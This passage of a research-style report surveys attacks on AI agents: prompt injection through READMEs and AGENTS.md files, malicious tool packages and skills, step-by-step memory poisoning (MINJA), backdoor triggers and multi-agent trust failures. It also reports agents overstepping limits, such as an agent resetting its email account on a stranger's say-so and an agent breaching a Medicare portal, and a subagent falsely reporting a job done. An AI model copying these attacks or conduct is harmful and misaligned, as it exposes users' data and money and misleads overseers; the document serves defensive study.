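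Meta disabled the assistant's recovery tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links already sent. It put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told the owners to choose new passwords. It also promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes elsewhere on its platforms. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but attacks reportedly continued after that (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*).

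People disagree about how much the AI was to blame. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code. 404 Media presents the takeovers as a warning about handing critical support work to a chatbot. Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, and faults Meta for building a support bot that could hand over an account in one go.

Meta is probably right about where the check belonged. A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but an owner who had lost access to an old mailbox could have sent exactly the same message as an attacker, and no model could tell them apart by reading it. "Functioned as intended" is still a generous description, because Meta had connected the assistant to a process that could change another person's password, and for six weeks relied on the word of whoever was using the chat.

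### Customer-service agents that take a name on trust

Other companies' support agents have similar gaps. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes work that De Ceukelaire presented at the hacking conference DEF CON 34. In a few weekends, the work earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. Many of the attacks exploited how the software around an agent determined who was writing.

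Some agents that answered email looked up the customer named in the "From" line, which anyone can forge. Mail systems have ways to detect forged senders, but in one attack the message got through by carrying two sender addresses. The mail system checked the attacker's address and approved the message. The agent then used the victim's address to find the account and sent the victim's data to the attacker.

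In another attack, the attacker typed a fake earlier exchange into an email and formatted it as a quoted reply from the company's support staff. The support software displayed the quotation as a real message from the staff, and the agent treated it as internal approval for a $4,200 refund. Requiring a manager's approval for large refunds gives no protection if a customer can forge that approval.

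Codes and security questions also failed when the software around them was poorly designed. One agent limited how many times a user could guess a code sent by email, but it treated the same address written differently as a new one and allowed three more guesses. Some automated phone lines identified callers by their number, which a caller can fake. On another line, the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number, for which there are only 10,000 possibilities.

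Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude that human oversight alone doesn't make a system safe. An email can contain one version of its text for display and a different one in plain text, so a reviewer may approve a harmless request while the agent reads another. De Ceukelaire co-founded Intigriti, which published the work. The examples are all attacks worth showing to an audience, so they can't be used to estimate how many support agents would have resisted.

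The same confusion over rights occurs inside companies. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month-long test of two agents that employees used through Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents acted through service accounts with broad permissions instead of those of the employee who was asking. In conversations with several people, they leaked data from other employees' Gmail and Zoom accounts. They were confused deputies in Hardy's sense. One agent also kept its access to GitHub, where programmers store code, after the tester had disconnected it.

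An attacker may be able to steal every customer's data at once instead of targeting a particular customer. In a demonstration from *Pwn the Enterprise*, researchers took over a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and extracted the company's entire customer database. The injection they used no longer works. If an agent shares its memory between customers, a malicious user can also leave false notes there for the agent to act on later, which is one way to compromise the agent itself.

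### When strangers can talk to a personal agent

A personal agent has one owner, but other people can often send it messages. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they do in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026, they set up agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, stored notes and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents also managed their own email accounts. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

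The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own standing instructions. Contrary to OpenClaw's security advice, they served several users, and untrusted people had direct access to their chat channels. Some of what followed resulted from this configuration, although hurried owners may well configure their agents the same way.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she kept pressing, it mentioned that it could reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the password was gone. It had asked for permission before doing something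 drastic, but from the person who wanted the deletion instead of from its owner.

Shapira and colleagues also describe one case in which agents followed instructions from non-owners and another in which someone impersonated an owner. They distinguish a displayed identity from verified authority, a distinction the support agents missed when they relied on the "From" line. A name in a chat window doesn't show that a message came from the owner unless the harness ties that name to an account the owner controls.

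The study gives no failure rates and was not designed to estimate them. The researchers looked for single counterexamples, which are enough to prove that a weakness exists, and picked eleven cases to illustrate different ways of failing. Because they chose the cases for this purpose, the share of attacks that succeeded does not measure how often an agent obeys a stranger.

Some attacks in the study failed. The agents identified an injection broadcast to them as a policy violation, refused to help forge an email, and rejected a social engineering attempt. One agent kept to its permitted interface when a researcher wanted it to alter data files directly. When someone tried to look through the agents' configuration files, the agents coordinated with each other about the suspicious request. Contact between agents helped them in that case, but elsewhere in the study it also spread unsafe practices.

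## How does an agent come under an attacker's control?

The strangers in *Agents of Chaos* had to persuade an agent to do each thing they wanted. An attacker who compromises an agent gets more for the effort, because the agent can keep working for them. How an attacker does this depends on what they can access. A stranger can send an email, a software publisher can release an update, and an employee may be able to edit the agent itself.

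*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can't change the model or the harness but controls one of their inputs. This could be the user's request, content the agent reads, its memory, or an installed skill (a package of instructions and code for a particular job). Some attackers can also alter the software around the agent or supply the model.

The last column of the table separates attacks on real targets from researchers' demonstrations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes the two because an attack that works in a laboratory is not evidence that any released product is malicious.

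| Route | Access the attacker needs | Misplaced trust | Strongest evidence below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content read during a task | A way to put text where the agent will read it | The model follows the text as an instruction | Attack in use |
| Tool server or skill | A published package that operators install | The operator assumes the package does only what it advertises | Attack in use |
| Project instruction file | A way to write to the folder where the agent starts | The harness loads the file as the user's own instructions | Attack in use, stopped before the code ran |
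| Persistent memory | An ordinary account, if users share a memory | The agent treats stored notes as its own sound experience | Demonstration |
| Other software on the machine | A program running beside the agent | The agent's software mistakes the program's request for the user's | Demonstration |
| Edit rights on a platform | Permission to edit one agent | The platform lets one agent's code alter what other agents run | Demonstration |
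| Backdoored model | Influence over training or distribution | The operator assumes that a model which passed its tests will keep behaving that way | Demonstration |

### Content read during a task

Anyone can email the shop's records agent, and attackers can reach coding agents in a similar way through the documentation they read. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which researchers hid instructions in README files, which explain how to set up a software project. Agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

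The planted text may look routine. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team showed that ordinary set-up steps in a code repository could lead Claude Code to fetch and run an attacker's program. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* explains that the repository contained no obvious malicious code, yet the attacker gained command-line access to the developer's machine.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes an experiment in which researchers' code reached real companies. The code reported which programs had launched its installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

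Criminals have also used this route. beatmask's *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Now the Weapon* describes an attack on 17 February 2026 in which planted text caused a coding tool to leak the credentials for publishing software updates. It says the attack hit 4,000 machines, though this is a second-hand account. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that the Miasma worm targeted coding agents through GitHub repositories in June. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing dedicated tools for indirect prompt injection by August.

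### Tool servers and skills

When a company installs a tool server, the publisher's code handles whatever the agent sends it. Postmark, an email delivery service, has an official tool server that lets agents send email. A developer copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

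The model worked as intended when it called the tool to send an email, and the tool reported success. The extra recipient never appeared in the model's context, so training the model to resist injections would not have helped. The attacker controlled the tool, not the model, but a company using the package would have seen only an agent that sent its email correctly.

Koi guessed that the theft affected about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Download counts can include repeat and automated downloads, so the real numbers may be much lower. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but installed copies continued to steal emails.

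A skill can do similar damage with plain instructions. On 1 February 2026, Levi, a researcher auditing the skill marketplace ClawdHub, found nine malicious skills from a single attacker, which had about 6,880 downloads in total. An agent reads a skill's instructions to use it, so the attacker could direct agents through those instructions without exploiting a software flaw.

Malicious skills seem to be a small share of the total. A study that month confirmed 157 among nearly 100,000 skills from two registries, or about 0.16%, according to the security blog hackernoobtips. Some may have gone undetected, and the percentage doesn't show how often people install malicious ones.

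### Project instruction files

Coding agents look in the folder where they start for a file of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md. Developers use it to explain how to build and test a project. The harness loads the file automatically, so anyone who can write to the folder can instruct the agent. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, points out that a software package can add such a file during installation. Codex merges instructions from the user's own settings with those from the project's main folder and subfolders, and the package can write to all of these project folders.

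In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, where a coding agent had started a session. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a 13 KB file that resembled ordinary engineering guidelines, but an instruction near the end was to install a package called function-color before starting the user's task. The package was known malware, and Forever's monitoring software blocked it before any of its code ran.

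The malicious file was a real attack, but nobody knew how it had got there. Forever demonstrated that a web page could have delivered it, since a page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose both its name and its contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file gets no such check. Delivery through a web page has so far only been demonstrated.

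Forever then ran the original file against Codex on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced the attack on Claude Code. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack) reports that Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. About half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent in Downloads. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*), so its customers may not be typical.

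Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed. But the design is partly to blame, since a harness could ignore instruction files in Downloads or ask the user before loading one for the first time.

### Persistent memory

An agent that keeps notes can carry an attack from one session into another. Ruan and colleagues list what an attacker might plant in them: a malicious rule, a forged authorisation, a false fact, or an instruction that applies only under some condition. The attacker may need only an ordinary account. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) demonstrates this with MINJA, a method in which the attacker only asks the agent questions and never opens or edits its memory.

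MINJA works on agents that save past questions along with the reasoning they used, then retrieve similar cases as examples. Suppose the shop's front-desk agent kept one such memory for all its customers. An attacker who wanted it to give the wrong returns policy for a certain kettle would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The attacker asks about that kettle and appends a series of plausible reasoning steps that lead to a different product's policy.
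2. The agent writes its own "bridging steps" from the kettle to the wrong policy, and saves them with the question.
3. The attacker asks again several times, cutting part of the appended text each time, until the saved question looks ordinary but the false reasoning remains.
4. Another customer asks about the kettle. The agent retrieves the saved case and reasons the same way.

The attacker can log off after the third step. From then on the agent misleads other customers and any agent that relies on its answers, so a malicious user has created a compromised agent. A filter would have trouble finding the finished record because the question is harmless and the agent wrote the reasoning itself.

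Chu gives MINJA's injection success rate, which measures how often the false record gets into the memory, as 98.2%. The record harms someone else only if the agent then retrieves it for that person's question and follows it, so the share of victims who get a wrong answer is presumably lower. The attack also depends on a shared memory. If the shop kept a separate memory for each customer, the false record would affect only the attacker's own sessions.

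Agents may be harder to protect from attacks through their own memory and skills than from attacks through outside content. Ruan and colleagues tested a defence that revises itself after each failure. Against it, 1.0% of indirect injections succeeded, compared with 6.7% of attacks through memory and 10.2% through skills. The memory and skill tests began after the attacker had already planted the material, which gave those attacks an advantage.

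### Other software on the same machine

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is logged in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security company Manifold had found a flaw that let another extension start some of Claude's tasks by faking a mouse click.

The rogue extension had to be able to run code on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Claude for Chrome responded to clicks on a particular button there without checking the browser's flag for whether a click came from a person or a program, so it accepted the extension's click as the user's request. The flaw was the same with Opus, Sonnet or Fable selected, because the model played no part in checking the click.

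This gave the attacker only partial control. The fake click could start any of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document, but the attacker couldn't write new instructions. By default, the user had to approve the task, but it ran immediately if the user had switched on "Act without asking". Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 when the user's approval was required and 9.6 when it wasn't.

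The list of nine tasks was a partial fix for an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which let other extensions give Claude any prompt. LayerX researchers reported that flaw in April, and Anthropic responded by restricting other extensions to the list. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, this limited the requests other extensions could make without limiting which extensions could make them. Manifold reported the fake clicks on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, and as of 14 July it had not released a fix.

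### Edit rights on an agent platform

The people who build a company's agents need permission to edit them. A dishonest employee may have that permission, and an outsider may get it by stealing an employee's login. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) shows that an attacker could do a lot of damage in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for customer-service chatbots, with permission to edit just one agent's playbook, or conversation plan.

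Playbooks can include Python code. In each customer's project, Google ran this code in one environment shared by all the agents that used the feature. Varonis found that one agent's code could overwrite the file that ran the code for all the agents. An attacker's replacement file could read whole conversations, copy them to an outside server and reply to users in the chatbot's name, for example to ask them to re-enter their password.

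The attacker could then restore the original playbook, so the agent would look normal in Google's console while the replacement file kept running. The logs did not record the change. Google's controls against sending data outside the project did not cover the shared environment, which had open access to the internet.

This flaw let the attacker's program answer in the chatbot's place, and The Hacker News (2026) contrasts it with the many flaws that work by fooling the model. Varonis tested the attack only in its own environment and knows of no real-world use before the fix. It reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June.

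### A backdoored model

An operator can secure every tool and folder and still install a model that someone has tampered with. A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a rare phrase, a date or a combination of topics. Matsuoka writes the general pattern as a rule with two cases:

behaviour = malicious, if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

behaviour = normal, if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

T, the test for the trigger, can depend on the current input x, the environment e (such as documents and tool descriptions), the stored memory m and the state of the harness h. Testing the model in a chat window may therefore miss a trigger that depends on a particular tool or on several turns of conversation.

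The original developer has the most opportunity to add a backdoor. According to Matsuoka, people who contaminate training data or distribute modified versions of an open model can also add one. Later safety training may not remove the backdoor. Chu cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which deliberately trained triggers survived standard safety training.

A clean model can show the same pattern if the hidden rule is in its memory or in a skill, so replacing the model won't always solve the problem. In either case, the damage depends on what the agent can do. Matsuoka observes that a backdoored model running on an isolated computer cannot send data out by itself.

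Researchers have produced each of these kinds of implant in the laboratory. Matsuoka also considers a larger scenario, in which many agents carry a hidden rule and a later message triggers destruction across all of them. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

### How long the attacker keeps control

Chu sorts attacks into four classes by how much time passes between planting something and the harm it causes. The examples below apply these classes to the shop.

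| Class | Gap between planting and harm | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | None: both happen within one call to the model | An email makes the records agent misreport an order in its next reply |
| Session-persistent | Ends within the same session | A delivery note read early in a session distorts a refund summary an hour later |
| Cross-session | Spans two or more sessions, through stored memory | The agent saves a false note about a customer and acts on it next month |
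| Not bound by sessions | Open-ended | A trigger in the model's weights waits for a certain phrase, or months of exaggerated complaints slowly change what the agent counts as damage |

Cross-session attacks are hard to investigate because planting an instruction looks like a normal write to memory, the harm starts with a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Slow changes without a planted instruction are even harder to investigate, and Chu expects them to show up only in statistics across hundreds of sessions. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests either of these classes. Ruan and colleagues' memory tests cover part of this gap, but they leave out the planting step.

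The timing classes don't measure how long an attacker stays in control. The Postmark package could steal an email seconds after a company installed the bad version, and it kept stealing emails until someone removed it. The cleanup an operator has to do depends on where the attacker's influence is stored.

If an email hijacks the records agent for one task and leaves nothing behind, ending the session ends the attack. The cause of a lasting compromise is in a memory, a package or a settings file, and the operator has to find it. Forever reports that the planted AGENTS.md file made the agent rewrite its own configuration, so deleting the file might not have been enough. If an attacker replaces the agent, as in Varonis's demonstration, correcting its instructions doesn't help, and the operator has to rebuild the agent's environment and remove the access that allowed the change.

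### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its instructions without being attacked. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of the breach until September. Matsuoka's list of real incidents also includes agents that crossed boundaries on their own.

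The owner of a breached portal may see the same unauthorised access whether or not an attacker controls the agent, but the threat is different. Without an attacker, nobody picks the most valuable target, hides the evidence or rewrites a message until it works. There is no planted text for a filter to catch and no malicious package to remove. The cause is how the agent pursued a task that someone legitimately gave it, so the developer has to change how the model behaves when it meets a restriction.

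Some remedies work whether an attacker or the agent's own persistence leads it to a forbidden action. An agent without network access to a portal can't break into it, and a policy check can block a forbidden action whatever the reason for it. However, training agents to stop at restrictions would not have protected users of the fake Postmark package, because their agents were using it only to send the emails they were supposed to send.

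## Why do agents act on what a compromised agent tells them?

An attacker who controls the shop's records agent can't take money directly, because that agent reads email and order files but has no access to payments. The attacker needs the other agents to act on the records agent's reports, and they usually will, since the shop set them up to rely on each other's work.

### From an email to a refund

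Suppose an attacker buys a £180 kettle that works perfectly. They send an email that takes control of the records agent, then complain in the chat that the kettle arrived broken. The false claim reaches the payment service in four steps:

1. The email states that the kettle arrived broken and tells the records agent to treat this as confirmed. The claim comes from an outsider, whose text has no authority.
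2. The records agent reports to the front-desk agent that the files confirm the damage and that a refund is due. It doesn't mention the email.
3. The front-desk agent tells the payments agent to refund £180.
4. The payments agent sends the request to the payment service with the shop's credentials.

The second step drops the claim's source, and the third turns the claim into an instruction. The attacker still gets paid even if the front-desk agent follows Anthropic's rule that a subagent's report is only information, because the agent believes the report and then gives the order itself.

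In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested a system much like the shop. Five agents handled customers, the database, company policy, transactions and supervision, and together decided 20 refund, exchange and warranty cases. In each run, the researchers replaced the messages on one channel between two agents with plausible false information and let everything else proceed normally. An attack counted as successful if the system wrongly decided a case it normally got right. In one example, rewriting the database agent's message turned a correct denial into an approval.

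The other agents treated the database agent's reports as facts, but they were more sceptical of messages from the customer-facing agent. The claim in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) that agents treat all incoming messages equally therefore seems too strong. But these agents judged a message by its sender's role, and a compromised database agent keeps its role. Identity credentials would not expose a false report either, because they would correctly confirm that the database agent sent it.

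### When another subagent objects

The front-desk agent has only one source of information about the kettle, but *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studies orchestrators that have several. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents. One secretly aims to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the other three are loyal to the user. The orchestrator can't inspect or change any files itself, so it has to decide whose advice to take and who does the work.

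The researchers built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios involving planted instructions, malicious skills, poisoned memories and multi-stage attacks. They ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses: OpenCode, OpenClaw or Pi. Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required.

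When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let it govern the work in 72.0% of cases. This is an unweighted average across the 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%.

The denominator includes only runs with such a contradiction, and Mao and colleagues don't say how many there were. In OpenCode, among tasks where some subagent gave an unsafe response, evidence contradicted the risky response in 16.2% when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult and in 35.2% when it had to consult all four. The researchers count 760 runs, or 2.7% of all valid runs, in which the risky subagent stayed in charge after a contradiction. Orchestrators thus handled disagreement badly, but most runs contained no such disagreement.

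A judge model gave the end state of every valid run a final-harm score from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more harm. A run scores 20 if it ends safely because the agents avoided the danger, and 0 only if they actively block it. The table shows the eight OpenCode systems.

| Orchestrator | Acted on the risky response despite a contradiction | Average final-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% | 20.5 |
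| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% | 27.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 13.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 17.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 34.3 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 17.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 31.3 |

The two Kimi models handled contradictions worst but had the lowest harm scores. A system that rarely acts dangerously can score well overall even if it ignores most objections. The judge model's decisions about who stayed in charge matched human experts' decisions in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs, so the general pattern is probably sound, but the exact rate for any one system is less certain.

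In OpenCode tasks where the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time. The remaining tasks didn't all end badly. Across the OpenCode tasks, systems carried out the dangerous action 42.6% of the time when they adopted an unsafe recommendation and 12.2% of the time when they didn't.

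One run shows how a subagent can keep control of a task after another subagent raises a warning. A user asked for documentation of an installed skill that contained planted instructions. GPT-5.6-Luna, the orchestrator, gave one subagent permission to edit the skill and another permission only to read it. The read-only subagent warned that the planted instructions still worked. The orchestrator passed this warning to the editing subagent, which left the instructions in place and reported that the job was done.

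The danger spread less often when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when the correction came afterwards (56.5%). Once a system had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

The labels on the subagents also influenced the orchestrator. Some tasks correctly labeled whether each subagent came from the orchestrator's own model family, and others reversed those labels. Orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were correct and 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on who finally controlled the work was much smaller, a rise from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paired examples published by Mao and colleagues, the set of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

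Hiding the labels in systems run by Minimax-M3 improved 20 of 24 measurements, though final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Verifying the labels raised final harm in all three, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. A verified label shows which model is speaking, and an orchestrator may wrongly treat that as a reason to believe that model.

### What a new subagent inherits

TrustFork's subagents exist before the task begins, but many agents create subagents as they work. For example, if the front-desk agent creates one to draft an apology, the harness has to determine how much of the parent's context and which of its permissions to pass on.

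In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and asked whether the compromise could spread. They listed rules that a safe system should follow, such as giving a subagent only the memory and tools its role requires. They checked three open-source agent frameworks against these rules, then tested attacks on OpenClaw, keeping most of its default settings but turning on command-line access.

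In OpenClaw, a subagent that holds its own continuing conversation starts with a copy of its parent's context:

child's memory at creation = parent's memory at time t₀

If a parent agent's memory contains a planted instruction when it is copied to a child agent, the child's memory contains it too. If the child creates subagents in the same way, they also get the instruction. Deleting it from the parent later doesn't remove the copies.

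To test this, the researchers told the main agent to read out a file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, and told the subagent nothing about the file. When they sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file. The test shows that a rule can pass from a main agent to its subagent. It doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant such a rule, because the researchers gave the original instruction themselves.

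Permissions spread in much the same way. By default, an OpenClaw subagent receives every tool except those for managing sessions, and it can fall back on its parent's login credentials. In another test, a subagent created for an unrelated purpose followed instructions to run a program disguised as a music file, and set it to start whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw blocked none of these steps.

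Two further tests showed how one agent can undermine another's work. In the first, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe while a compromised subagent changed the contents, so the record was wrong. In the second, a subagent shut down another subagent that the same parent had created, because someone in its own conversation told it to. An attacker could use this to shut down an agent that monitors for attacks.

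Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other companies, which suggests that changing the model won't fix them. They report working demonstrations but no success rates. The other two frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, start each subagent with a prompt written for its role, so a planted instruction spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt. But neither framework formally limits each role to particular tools, and the researchers attribute most of the two frameworks' extra safety to their having fewer features.

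Their proposed remedy fixes a subagent's permissions when its parent creates it, and never lets them exceed the parent's own. Subagents would receive only the parts of the parent's memory that they need for their role. They would also check a shared list of withdrawn information before acting, so deleting a planted instruction from the parent would disable the copies. This depends on labelling memories correctly when the agent saves them, which the researchers leave for later work.

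### Hijacked orchestrators and prompts that copy themselves

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that text in a file could take over a system's control flow, the order in which it calls its agents and tools. In one attack, an orchestrator asked a file-reading agent to open a malicious file, such as a saved email attachment. It then told a code-running agent to run the file, which gave the attacker control of the user's computer.

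The file-reading agent could not run code, and the attacker had no direct contact with the agent that could, but the orchestrator connected the two agents. In several cases, after a subagent refused to run the harmful code for safety reasons, the system found another way to run it. In one case, the orchestrator read the file again and ran the attacker's program. A subagent's refusal is only another report to its orchestrator, which may ignore it or give the job to another agent.

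These experiments used older systems, but TrustFork shows that orchestrators running on 2026 models still sometimes follow a dangerous response after an uncompromised subagent has objected. Its attacks differ from those in the 2025 experiments, so comparing the results doesn't show whether the problem has become less common.

A self-replicating prompt contains instructions for an agent to do something harmful and to copy the prompt into the messages it sends. Agents that read those messages may then do the same. Lee and Tiwari showed such prompts spreading from one language model to another in 2024, and another early experiment, Morris II, spread them through email assistants.

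*AgentWorm* (2026) reports that a self-replicating attack passed through several agents running unmodified OpenClaw software. The test network was designed to reproduce the structure of real OpenClaw deployments, so this is stronger evidence than an attack on a simplified model of an agent, though the attack was demonstrated only on machines the researchers controlled. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on attacks between agents as largely exploratory compared with research on protecting a single model's prompt.

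Whether such a prompt keeps spreading depends roughly on how many new agents each infected agent infects. If each infected agent sends the prompt to k new agents, and each of them follows and copies it with probability p, one infection causes k × p new infections on average. The outbreak tends to grow if k × p is above 1 and die out if it is below. With a 1% success rate, each infected agent would have to reach more than 100 others for the outbreak to grow. More resistant models can therefore stop many outbreaks even if they sometimes fail, though an agent that posts in a large group chat might still reach enough readers.

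### Chains, central orchestrators and peers

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central orchestrator exchanges messages with all the others. In a mesh, the agents are peers and any of them can message any other. The shop's three agents form a star, but a refund passes through them in sequence, as in a chain, from the records agent to the front desk to payments.

Li and colleagues found that a false message did the most damage in layouts with few connections between agents. In their customer-service system, the average attack success rate was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh. The most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The tests used open-weight models, several of them small, so the comparison between layouts is probably more informative than the exact rates.

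The mesh result may understate the risk from a compromised agent. The researchers corrupted one channel at a time, so the honest database agent in a mesh could still send its true report to the other agents. A compromised database agent could send the same false report to all of them.

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's whole answer and sent the replacement to every agent connected to it. They were studying bias rather than attacks, and used three prediction tasks, such as whether a hospital would readmit a patient. Decisions again changed the most in chains and rings, and less in meshes and fully connected networks. In a star, replacing the central agent's answer had more effect than replacing an outer agent's. But every agent had the full details of each case, so it could check the false answer against them. The shop's payments agent has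 no such details, and connecting it to more agents wouldn't give it any unless one of them had seen the evidence.

Layout has a different effect when the user is the attacker. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to teams in each layout. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an older model, completed them.

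| Layout | Browser tasks | Code-writing tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No layout was safest in every setting. The star layout did badly on browser tasks, probably because its orchestrator split a request into small actions and each specialist saw only its own part. Agents in the mesh saw the whole goal and could refuse it. On coding tasks, the chain passed work from a designer to a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

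Much of this difference disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement and none of the harmful code-writing requests. But a model that refuses harmful requests may still have no reason to doubt a false report, such as a claim that a kettle arrived broken.

### When more agents make a system safer

The case for adding reviewers rests on their making different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each approve a false claim 10% of the time, and the shop pays if at least two approve. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of paying a false claim is:

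3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If they all make the same mistakes, it remains 10% and the shop has paid for two useless reviewers.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

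Majority voting can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. These models were not under attack, and an attacker can make shared failures more likely by choosing text that misleads many models.

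In one TrustFork run, a reviewer repeated the failure it should have caught. The user asked for programming advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The worker read the page and deleted the file. The reviewer, a copy of the same model, opened the page to check the worker's summary and followed the same instruction. It confirmed that the summary covered the right topics, and the final answer didn't mention the deletion.

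In TrustFork, corrections worked better when they came from a subagent outside the orchestrator's model family. After such a correction, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks, compared with 24.0% after a correction from a subagent in its own family. The order of consultation may explain some of this gap, because orchestrators had consulted the risky subagent first much more often in the same-family cases.

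Simply consulting more subagents helped less. OpenCode orchestrators accepted unsafe claims in 63.8% of tasks when they could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 33.5% when they had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the danger spread fell by only about five percentage points. The extra responses included more evidence both for and against the risky response.

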